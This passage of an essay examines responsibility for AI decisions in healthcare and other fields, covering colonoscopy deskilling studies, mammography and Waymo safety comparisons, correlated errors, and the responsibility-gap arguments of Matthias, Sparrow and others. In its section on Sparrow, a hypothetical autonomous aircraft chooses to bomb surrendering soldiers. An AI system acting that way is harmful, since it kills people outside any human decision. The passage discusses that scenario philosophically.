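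But the developer loses this revenue only if its customers find out and leave. Those customers are hospitals, which may find it expensive to switch once they have rebuilt their clinics around one company's software. The patients who were harmed usually had no part in choosing it. Lawsuits would have to impose the financial loss instead, and a developer may be able to absorb even a large one. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover all of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Yet the whole settlement is only a little over 1% of the $131 billion the company had on hand in October 2026, according to Mowshowitz's calculation in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026).

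Very large harms create the opposite problem. A company can't lose more than it owns, so once a disaster is big enough to bankrupt it, a worse one costs its owners nothing more. Sellers reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover. Small companies reach this limit much sooner. A start-up that rents a large developer's model and sells renewal software to clinics may have only a few million dollars to lose, so it is in much the same position as the doctor who is about to retire.

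The person who makes a decision for a company also may not share the company's losses if it goes wrong. A doctor who takes a bribe loses her own licence, but a manager who cancels the monitoring may collect a bonus this year and work somewhere else by the time anyone notices. The developer could hold back part of the manager's pay for several years and cancel it if problems emerge, which would come close to the bond that Becker and Stigler proposed. Without something like this, the risk to a developer's revenue and reputation may deter a policy of cutting corners, but it gives individual employees little reason to worry about one woman's potassium level.

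### Whether doctors lose skills they stop using

Hospitals can rely on doctors to check software only while they have doctors who could make the decision without it. The most discussed evidence that AI may weaken this ability comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor called an endoscopist uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Some of these growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected growths on the screen, and the endoscopist decides what to remove.

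*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool for colonoscopy in late 2021. The tool then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. All 19 endoscopists were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

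Before the AI tool arrived, endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. The researchers suggest that endoscopists came to rely on the tool and became less motivated and less focused without it.

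The patients may have changed as well as the doctors. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 795 colonoscopies in the earlier period and 1,382 in the later one, including those done with AI. Busier endoscopists might have hurried as they withdrew the camera and looked for growths. Zhou, a gastroenterologist at Stanford whose own unit stopped using a similar tool after seeing no benefit, adds in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025) that the researchers did not report how long endoscopists spent on this step.

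Results from the days when the AI was on make the deskilling explanation less certain. Endoscopists found adenomas in 25.3% of patients on those days, compared with 28.4% before the tool arrived, though that difference could be due to chance. If lost skill were the only cause, the tool should have made up for at least some of the loss, and perhaps it did. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered detection, whether the AI was on or off. Budzyń and colleagues conclude instead that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with endoscopists whom AI had already made worse.

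*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) repeats another published objection, that the number of adenomas found per examination should have fallen significantly if endoscopists had lost skill, but did not. This objection is weaker than it sounds because the average did fall by about a fifth, from 0.54 to 0.43, which is similar to the relative drop in the detection rate, and the study was too small to rule out chance. The number of advanced adenomas, the most dangerous kind, did not fall at all, but endoscopists found few of them in either period.

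In Norway, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill among 13 endoscopists who worked first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The six experienced endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. For the seven less experienced endoscopists, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better than their initial one.

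The Norwegian result has limitations too. Several of the less experienced endoscopists did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, and they had been gaining experience for about two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The measure also depends on endoscopists' own estimates of polyp size.

Both studies may be right, because Budzyń and colleagues tested endoscopists who were still using AI on other days, while Pedersen and colleagues tested endoscopists after the tool was gone. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both studies, and his Norwegian co-authors suggest that the effect may be temporary. That would be reassuring for a hospital that loses its software, but less so for everyday supervision, since a doctor who checks software keeps working alongside it, as the Polish endoscopists did.

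*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. Pedersen and colleagues describe a three-year study by Okumura in which endoscopists' detection without AI held steady after they began using AI. Those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. As in Norway, three years of practice could have masked a decline.

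### Practice for future supervisors

Junior doctors who start out with AI may never acquire skills that experienced doctors already have and could lose. *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, an opinion article, describes this failure to acquire skills as especially harmful. Junior doctors learn which blood results matter for which drugs by handling routine prescription renewals, which are also among the first tasks a hospital would give to software.

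*Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that trainees and other less experienced endoscopists detected more adenomas when using AI. It is not known how well people trained with AI perform later without it, and the review calls this the priority for future research.

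Experiments outside medicine give some reason to worry. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles with a simulated AI assistant and then without it. Those who had asked for help did worse once the assistant was gone. Struggling participants may have been more likely to ask, so the help may not have caused all of the difference. People also asked more often when they gave up less by asking, and doctors give up almost nothing by asking software that is on every doctor's screen.

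How people use an AI assistant seems to matter more than whether they have one. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that people left less of their thinking to the assistant when feedback made them reflect on how they were using it. It also cites research in which assistants prevented the usual loss of performance by guiding users towards their own answers instead of giving answers directly. Those users still did no better than people who had worked without AI. A hospital could ask junior doctors to make their own decision before seeing the software's, though this would take up much of the time the software was meant to save.

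Hospitals may not notice a shortage of skilled supervisors until it is too late to fix it quickly. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that data on AI use mostly record how people apply skills they already have, and show little about whether newcomers are learning them. The paper doesn't claim that AI is already eroding learning widely. But a renewal service can seem to work well for years while its supervisors are doctors who trained before the software arrived. Replacing them would take at least eleven years from the start of university.

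Airlines faced this problem earlier. In 2013 the US regulator urged them to let pilots fly by hand more often, because constant autopilot use could weaken pilots' ability to recover an aircraft in trouble. Hospitals could similarly reserve some decisions for doctors working without AI. In the renewal example, having doctors decide one renewal in ten would raise the average cost from $7 to $8.50, because training and validating the model would cost as much as before.

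A single hospital has little reason to pay the extra $1.50, because the doctors it trains can take their skills to a competitor. Governments already subsidise medical training. According to the Congressional Research Service, Medicare's payments to teaching hospitals cover part of the cost of supervising residents and of the additional tests residents may order while they learn. Medicare could also help pay for practice without AI as another cost of training.

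## How reliability compares, and what an error rate leaves out

The cost comparison assumed that one renewal in 100,000 causes serious harm, whether a doctor or software decides. If software were much safer than doctors, it would be harder to justify keeping a doctor in charge just so someone can answer for mistakes. Researchers have compared AI systems with trained people in medicine, driving and the courts. The AI did better in many of these comparisons, but most measured something narrower than the harm it would cause or prevent in everyday use.

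### Medicine

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan and helped them spot suspicious areas.

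In a screening trial, radiologists with AI support found 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for radiologists without it. Both groups correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who didn't have cancer. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at one screening and found before the next is due. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. That difference could be due to chance, but the trial did show that AI-supported screening was not worse by more than the 20% margin the researchers had set in advance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of the field, reports that the AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44.2%. At least one radiologist still read every scan, so the trial did not test AI alone.

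There is less evidence on AI alone. The same review describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which each woman's scan was read in several ways. AI alone found 0.98 times as many cancers as two radiologists (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.04), which met the trial's standard for being no worse. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), by a team from Google and several British hospitals and universities, reports a test of Google's software on old scans from 115,973 women. The software flagged 54.1% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed within 39 months of the scan, while the first radiologist to read each scan had flagged 43.7%. It correctly cleared 94.3% of healthy women, compared with 95.2% for the first radiologist.

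Language models have also done well at diagnosis. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave OpenAI's o1 model the records of real emergency patients at a Boston hospital and asked for likely diagnoses. Two senior physicians did the same task, and two others scored the answers without knowing which came from the model. In the version that *Science* published in April 2026, the model got the diagnosis right or nearly right at triage in 67.1% of 76 cases, compared with 50.0% to 55.3% for the physicians, as epocrates reports. In the earlier version, the model's lead over the better physician shrank from about 11 percentage points at triage to about 4 at admission, when more was known about the patients. Brodeur and colleagues caution that much of emergency doctors' work is deciding who needs treatment first and where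 to send patients, which the experiment did not test.

Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) looked at harm more directly in *First, do NOHARM*. They built 100 test cases from real questions that primary care doctors had sent to specialists, and asked a panel of physicians to rate how much each possible action would help or hurt the patient. Following the advice of the 24 AI systems tested could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, compared with 37% for doing nothing. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

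Many AI systems outscored 101 American generalist physicians on the same cases, including the physicians who had AI help. The scoring may have favoured the models because it often counted a step as missing if the answer implied it without stating it, which could penalise busy doctors who write short answers.

Decisions that reviewers rate as better may not make patients noticeably healthier. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) describes a tool that OpenAI and Penda Health, a chain of Kenyan clinics, tested in 39,849 visits. The tool checked the decisions of clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma. Physicians who reviewed the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it.

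Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial of an almost identical tool with 9,691 patients at 16 of Penda's clinics (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Treatment seldom failed in either group, so a small benefit to patients would have been hard to detect. The tool did improve clinicians' notes and treatment plans.

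### Driving

Driverless taxis provide the best evidence on AI systems that decide without a person approving each decision. Waymo, which operates them in several American cities, publishes much of it. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It compares Waymo's crashes with police records of human drivers' crashes in the same places and on the same types of road. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes that caused any injury, caused a serious injury or set off airbags. Injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections were 96% less frequent, and no type of crash was significantly more frequent.

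Waymo has since extended the comparison to 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026. It reports 82% fewer injury crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. Waymo does these calculations itself, but outsiders can check them because they are based on crash reports that the company must file with federal regulators.

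*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund, compares Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers. Driverless car companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while human drivers never tell the police about roughly half of their crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' reports and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The researchers had to judge which crashes to keep, but even if they had wrongly discarded half of the crashes that belonged in the count, Waymo's rate would still have been 36% lower.

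Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where it had driven relatively little. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they don't have to publish how far their cars drive. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the types of crash that driverless and human-driven cars have. This allows it to include every company that reports crashes, but it can't show which cars crash less often.

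### Courts

Judges in many American courts see a risk score when they decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The score estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again.

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg et al., 2018) studied arrests in New York City between 2008 and 2013. It tested an algorithm trained to predict who would miss a court date, the only risk that New York law told judges to consider. In a simulation, the algorithm reduced missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed dates.

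Nobody knows whether the defendants whom judges jailed would have come to court. A judge may have noticed something worrying that was not in the data, in which case the algorithm would be wrong to release that defendant. The researchers checked for this by comparing lenient and stricter judges who handled similar cases. They started with the defendants whom lenient judges had released, so they did not have to guess how jailed defendants would have behaved. The algorithm then chose which of these defendants to jail until it had jailed as many as a stricter judge would. It still did better than the stricter judges.

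*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result from a more recent experiment in Dane County, Wisconsin, which randomly showed or withheld a risk score in about 1,900 cases. The score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and following it alone would have produced worse decisions than the judge's. It was a simple points system based on a defendant's age and criminal record, considerably less sophisticated than Kleinberg's algorithm. Whether AI decides better than judges therefore depends partly on which system a court uses. It also depends on how many needless days in jail are considered as bad as one missed court date, and accuracy figures can't settle that.

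### From a study to everyday use

Waymo's comparisons are with all human drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. A city considering replacing its taxi drivers would want to know how Waymo compares with sober professionals. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles that used a stricter comparison group than usual. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than people driving the newest cars, which have better safety features. That stricter group can still include drunk drivers.

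In July 2026, a research programme at Hunter College and the advocacy group Open Plans tried to compare Waymo with New York City's for-hire drivers. Open Plans' *Robotaxis in New York City Could Spike Congestion* warned that robotaxis might cause more serious crashes. The report put Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury at 1.5 times the drivers' rate. Miller (2026), in *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?*, objects that one-third of the statistical case is a single crash in which a speeding Tesla hit a line of stopped cars, one of which then bumped an empty Waymo. If so, the report seems to rest on about three crashes. A count of three is compatible with a long-run average from about 0.6 to 8.8, so Waymo's true rate could be well below the drivers' rate or several times as high. Gothamist's *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers* also carries a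 note in which the researchers cite "data discrepancies" in the city's figures. It would be unwise to rely on the 1.5 figure until they resolve these.

In medicine, the alternative to AI is sometimes no doctor at all. A patient who would wait months for a specialist might reasonably accept software that is worse than the specialist if it is better than waiting.

Studies also miss some errors because nobody learns the right answer. Kelly and colleagues' software found 91.3% of cancers when they counted only those that the original screening had caught, but 54.1% when they also counted cancers that doctors diagnosed later. The first figure left out cancers that the radiologists had missed. Tests that score prescribing software by how often it agrees with doctors, as Utah's renewal pilot does, have a similar weakness, since software that repeats a doctor's mistake would count as correct.

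Changes in patients and equipment are another difficulty. Kelly and colleagues used scans from 2016 to decide how suspicious a scan had to look before the software flagged it. In 2023 they ran the software at 12 London screening sites without letting it affect care. It flagged 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers flagged 3.8% and 5.3%. The difference was roughly 260 women in the first 3,678 cases. The software was still good at telling which scans were more suspicious, but the threshold no longer suited the women and machines at those sites. After about two weeks the team raised the threshold, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. Driverless cars could have similar problems in new places, since none of the cities in Waymo's comparison gets much snow, for example.

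Finally, a developer may have replaced an AI system by the time a study of it appears. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) reports that the Swedish trial tested version 1.7.0 of Transpara. The trial began recruiting women in April 2021 and reported interval cancers in January 2026. The Kenyan trial used a May 2025 release of GPT-4o, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their results as a benchmark for that moment, since newer models will probably do better. That is likely true on average, but a new version can fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. A hospital buying AI has to choose between an older version with good evidence and a newer one that is probably better but less thoroughly tested.

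### A thousand clinicians and one model

Even a perfectly measured error rate leaves out whether errors happen together. Suppose 1,000 clinicians each make one decision a day, and each errs 1% of the time, independently of the others. They make 10 errors on an average day, and the worst day in ten years would probably have only about 23.

Now suppose one model makes all 1,000 decisions each day, also with a 1% error rate, but its errors have a shared cause. In the extreme case, it gets every decision right on 99 days out of 100 and every decision wrong on the other day. It still averages 10 errors a day, so the expected harm is the same. But every few months, it makes 1,000 errors in a single day.

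Real systems are likely to fall somewhere between these extremes. If n decisions each have a probability p of being wrong, and any two errors have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the number of errors is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

and its square root, the standard deviation, shows how far a typical day strays from the average.

| Correlation between errors (ρ) | Average errors per day | Standard deviation |
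|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent clinicians) | 10 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 10.4 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 |
| 1 (all right or all wrong) | 10 | 99.5 |

A correlation of only 0.01 more than triples the day-to-day variation, but it would be almost impossible to notice by comparing a few pairs of decisions. The variation matters because an intensive care unit that can find beds for 23 patients with dangerous potassium levels can't find them for 1,000.

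Terrible days come from a shared flaw that affects many patients at once, such as a laboratory changing the units in which it reports potassium, or a faulty software update. The London screening sites had a mild version of this when the software flagged too many women at both services. Other shared flaws don't show up in the daily totals. If the model always fails on one rare type of patient, and about ten such patients arrive each day, its totals will look just like the clinicians', but its errors will fall on that one type. A patient of that type has a 99% chance of a correct decision from a randomly chosen clinician and no chance from the model, however many times she comes back.

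Correlated errors also make second opinions less useful. If two doctors each err 1% of the time, independently of each other, both will be wrong about the same patient only once in 10,000 cases. Asking the same model twice may achieve almost nothing. Wu and colleagues found that teams of models from different companies did better than teams in which one company's models reviewed their own work, and suggest that different companies' models make partly different mistakes. People and AI may complement each other in the same way. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing one of two radiologists with software, the new pairing found 231 cancers that the two radiologists had missed, but missed 40 that the radiologists had found.

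Doctors' errors are also correlated, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and follow the same guidelines. A mistaken guideline can harm patients across a whole country for years. But some doctors will ignore it or notice that their patients are doing badly, whereas every copy of a model will make the same mistake until someone changes the model. The advantage of a single model is that the developer can correct the mistake everywhere at once, but only if somebody finds it.

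### How many clean cases rule out a rare failure

Testing the software before a hospital uses it works well for finding common mistakes of this kind, but finding rare ones takes a surprisingly large number of cases.

If software fails in a proportion p of cases, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below p, the hospital needs a test so long that software with that failure rate would have only a 5% chance of passing it without a failure. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives approximately

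p ≈ 3 / n

Under what statisticians call the rule of three, the true failure rate could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 100 after 300 cases without a failure. To show that renewal software seriously harms fewer than one patient in 100,000, the hospital would need 300,000 renewals with no serious harm. If one serious harm occurred, it would need about 474,000 renewals.

Waymo's figures show how much the number of cases matters. Its cars had no crashes causing serious injury or death in 67.1 million miles in Los Angeles. By the rule of three, their true rate there is probably below 0.045 per million miles, less than a third of the human rate of 0.15. They also had none in Atlanta, but over only 8.6 million miles. For that distance, the rule gives an upper limit of 0.35 per million miles, which is above the human rate of 0.22. The Atlanta record is encouraging but weak evidence on its own,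 because human drivers would have about two such crashes over that distance on average, and would have none about 15% of the time by luck alone.

Clinical trials are usually much too small to rule out rare harms. Reviewers in the Kenyan trial attributed no serious harm to the AI tool, which clinicians used with 4,693 of the patients in the analysis. Even if the reviewers were right every time, the tool could seriously harm as many as about one in 1,560 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

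The rule also assumes that cases are independent and that the software and its patients stay the same. Correlated errors break the first assumption. Suppose the software fails only when a laboratory changes how it reports results, which happens on one day in 1,000. A hospital could process 300,000 renewals in a few months without encountering such a day. To be 95% confident that these days occur less than once in 1,000, it would need about 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years. An update can break the second assumption, because a clean record with the old version is only partial evidence about the new one. Hospitals therefore have to keep looking for failures after they start using AI, since no practical test will find all of them beforehand.

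### Whether the safer system should decide

Suppose the evidence shows that renewal software seriously harms one patient in 500,000 and doctors seriously harm one in 100,000. Over 10 million renewals, the software would harm 20 people and the doctors 100. A hospital that kept the doctors so that there was always someone to blame would let 80 more people be seriously harmed. Those patients would presumably rather avoid the harm than have someone to blame for it. The hospital would also gain less accountability than it expected, because so few patients injured by negligence ever make a claim.

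This is a powerful argument. The reply that accountability helps make systems safe and keep them safe is better than the reply that blame is valuable in itself. People who must explain a failure have a reason to look for its cause, and the forum that questions them can insist that they fix the problem and compensate whoever was hurt. On this view, the software's low error rate depends partly on someone having to answer for its failures.

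The reply has merit because a single undetected failure can eliminate the software's advantage over the doctors. Suppose an update raises the software's rate of serious harm to one in 10,000. About 10 people are harmed if someone notices within 100,000 renewals, but about 100 are harmed if nobody notices for a million, which is enough to eliminate the advantage.

The example of driverless cars suggests that accountability also helps to establish whether a system is safe. Outsiders can test Waymo's claims because American regulators require companies to report crashes. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a journalist read the reports on 78 crashes serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. Waymo's competitors don't have to report their mileage, so outsiders don't know how far their cars have driven.

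But none of this requires a person to make each decision. Waymo has to report its crashes although nobody is driving, and a hospital could investigate harmful renewals and pay the injured patients without a doctor approving every prescription. The reply is a better argument for making organisations answer for their software than for keeping a doctor in charge of each renewal. It would support keeping the doctor only if doctors found errors that the organisation's own checks missed, and how well people review AI output is a separate question. Error rates also leave out that a patient may feel entitled to an explanation from whoever decided her case, even if the software is safer on average.

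Some of the disagreement is about facts that research could establish. The case for letting the safer system decide would be stronger if randomised trials compared AI alone with professionals, measured harm to patients, and found the same advantage for AI at new hospitals and after several software updates. It would be stronger still if hospitals that let software decide alone found and corrected errors as quickly as hospitals where doctors decide.

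The reply would gain support if the same software caused more harm, or if its faults lasted longer, in places where deployers did not have to report failures or compensate anyone. Researchers could compare states or countries with different rules, measuring the time from the first harmful error to its correction and the share of injured people who received compensation. Existing research on doctors offers the reply only limited support, since most of the studies Mello and colleagues reviewed found no link between the risk of being sued and the quality of care. The reply's defenders would probably do better to look for benefits from reporting and investigation than from lawsuits.

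## Can anyone be blamed for what a learning system decides?

A hospital can investigate a harmful prescription renewal and compensate the patient without deciding whether anyone was to blame, but she may still want to know. Suppose the software renewed her prescription overnight, and the engineers' best guess is that it gave little weight to one abnormal result because her readings had been steady for years. Nobody wrote that rule; the software had learned from millions of past renewals. The developer had tested the software carefully and the hospital was monitoring it, but neither found the problem before she collapsed.

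### Matthias's argument

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody is responsible in cases like this. His argument has four premises.

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which means knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. The maker of a learning system cannot predict or control what it will do in a particular case.
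3. The people who operate it often cannot supervise it closely enough to control it either.
4. Society will not give these systems up, because simpler programs cannot do the same work.

If all four are true, machines will cause more and more harm for which it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible.

Matthias bases the premise about control on how people already assign responsibility for ordinary machines. If someone uses a candle properly and burns down his house, he is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode. A manufacturer passes control of a machine to its operator by supplying a manual that describes how the machine will behave. Sometimes nobody has control, as when a NASA technician loses a remote-controlled vehicle in a Martian sandstorm, partly because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. In that case,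 society bears the loss and blames no one.

Matthias argues that makers lose control over their systems as programming changes. A traditional programmer writes every line and can find and fix any mistake. The developer of a neural network ends up with a large table of numbers that nobody can read directly, so she can learn how it behaves only by testing it. Some systems also keep learning while in use, and they learn by making mistakes. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waits will shrink, but it could not have predicted this wait. Matthias dismisses statistics about how often lifts go wrong, because they cannot rule out an error in a particular case.

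Some machines work too fast for anyone to follow or use information that their operators lack. Others are used because no expert is available, such as software that looks for lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist.

The renewal software fits most of this description. It does not learn between updates, so the developer can test the version that hospitals use, but no practical test would cover every combination of results. The premise about supervision fits less well, because the hospital has doctors who could have opened the kidney result. In the earlier cost example, carefully checking every renewal raised the price from $7 to $23. The hospital lacked control over this decision partly because it had chosen not to pay for those checks.

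### Sparrow's autonomous weapon

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that, without malfunctioning, bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The system had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who bombed the soldiers for the same reasons would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when the aircraft made the decision.

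The programmers of an autonomous weapon are to blame if they were careless. But if they warned the armed forces that it could choose the wrong target, responsibility passes to whoever sent it into battle. More importantly, a system that learns from experience can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Sparrow compares blaming them for those choices to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

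The commanding officer seems a better candidate for blame, because an officer who fires long-range artillery accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place. Sparrow agrees that the comparison holds for weapons that are merely unpredictable, but a shell does not choose its target. He argues that the more a weapon chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame an officer who did not control the choice.

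The remaining candidate for blame is the machine itself. Sparrow argues that holding something responsible means treating it as fit for punishment, and that punishment must make its subject suffer. An army could destroy the aircraft, but it would not suffer in a way that meant anything to a victim's family. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* disputes this step. Whether the law should treat AI systems as persons is a further question.

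Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for each death. He thinks child soldiers create the same problem, because a child can make decisions that no commander controls but is too young to be responsible for them.

This argument is harder to apply to the prescription. Sparrow thought the autonomous weapons of 2007 were still like artillery, and software that answers one narrow question is arguably more like a shell than a soldier. If so, by his reasoning, the managers who chose to use it are responsible. His objection also rests on what armies owe to the enemies they kill, whereas the hospital was trying to help the woman. If the software is safer than a doctor, using it gave her a better chance than she would have had without it.

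### Four gaps, and the wish to punish

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four gaps in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that other kinds of responsibility can be missing too.

- A culpability gap opens when nobody meets the conditions for blame, which may be true of the woman's renewal.
- A moral accountability gap opens when people cannot explain their own conduct to one another. The woman's doctor cannot tell her why the hospital kept her on the drug.
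- A public accountability gap opens when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to a public forum. If the hospital belongs to the state, members of parliament may ask about the renewal and learn that only a private company could investigate it.
- An active responsibility gap opens when the people who build or use a system do not see preventing harm as their job, or lack the ability or motivation to do it. The engineers might measure how much time the software saves without asking what it does when a patient's kidneys fail.

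A remedy for one gap may leave the others open. Software that displayed its reasons would help the doctor explain the renewal, but it would not make anyone culpable. A compensation fund would pay the woman but would not explain the renewal. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also point out that bureaucracies and companies could create such gaps without any learning machines. They propose designing the whole arrangement of people, rules and software to respond to the relevant human reasons, though they only sketch how.

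Danaher (2016), in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap*, argues that people who have suffered harm tend to look for a wrongdoer who deserves punishment. If robots cause more of the harm but are not fit subjects for blame, there will more often be no such wrongdoer. Danaher thinks this retribution gap is much harder to close than gaps in legal liability. An insurer can pay the woman, but punishing the insurer would make no sense. Her family might blame the pharmacist who dispensed the tablets, only because he was the last person involved.

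Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, replies that people should resist the urge for retribution, and cites the philosopher Königs's argument that penalties designed to prevent future harm can satisfy the public's desire for justice. A large fine might do this if the developer cut corners, but it is harder to justify if the developer was careful.

### Blame for choosing to use the system

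If a drunk driver hits someone, people blame him even though he did not know he would, because he knowingly took an unreasonable risk. By the same reasoning, the hospital's managers can be to blame without having controlled the woman's renewal. They chose to use the software knowing that some renewals would go wrong.

In a footnote, Matthias accepts that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but he calls this "a different point" and adds that no safer system may have been available. In *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, Schulzke answers Sparrow by looking for responsibility throughout the military chain of command, including the people who decide when and how to use a weapon. The Irish Times (2023) reports Matthias saying that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

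This reply is convincing when the risk was unreasonable. If the managers had cancelled the monitoring to save money, they would be to blame for an injury that monitoring would have prevented, even if they had never heard of the woman.

If they were careful, it is less clear whether anyone is to blame. Suppose, as before, that the software seriously harms 20 people over 10 million renewals and doctors would have harmed 100. The managers who chose the software took a reasonable risk, and it is hard to say what they should have done differently. Nobody may be to blame for the 20 injuries. But the same is true when a surgeon operates well and the patient dies of a known complication, and few people look for someone to blame in that case.

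### Many people who must answer

Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility* (2024), argues that AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. By responsibility he means answerability. On his account, a person can be answerable for a harm without having done anything wrong. It is enough that she caused or helped to cause it and had an obligation to guard against that kind of harm.

Kiener's main example is Bernard Williams's story of a lorry driver who runs over and kills a child through no fault of his own. The parents can expect the driver to tell them what happened and to assure them that he took care. It would be callous to say that the death had nothing to do with him. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner, who held that a reason does not disappear when we fail to act on it. For example, a parent who had good reason to take the children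 to the beach today, and didn't, should take them tomorrow or at least apologise. The driver had a duty to avoid hitting people, and now that he has hit someone, the next best thing he can do is answer to the parents for the child's death.

When an AI system causes harm, many people may be answerable for it. Kiener describes a self-driving car that crashes because its software sped up during a brief gap in fog and its owner had fitted tyres with poor grip. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. The engineer and the owner both had a duty to guard against crashes, so each is answerable for the whole accident, no matter how many other people are also answerable.

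In the woman's case, the list might include the engineers who chose the training data, the testers who missed the flaw and the managers who bought the software. She could ask any of them to account for their part.

Kiener recognises that this creates a new problem, because nobody has time to question everyone who contributed to every accident, and picking out a few would be arbitrary. Responsibility can be hard to assign even in accidents that don't involve AI. When the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crewman had fallen asleep and left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had not fitted a warning light. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the disaster to show that several people can clearly be responsible even when it is unclear how responsible each was.

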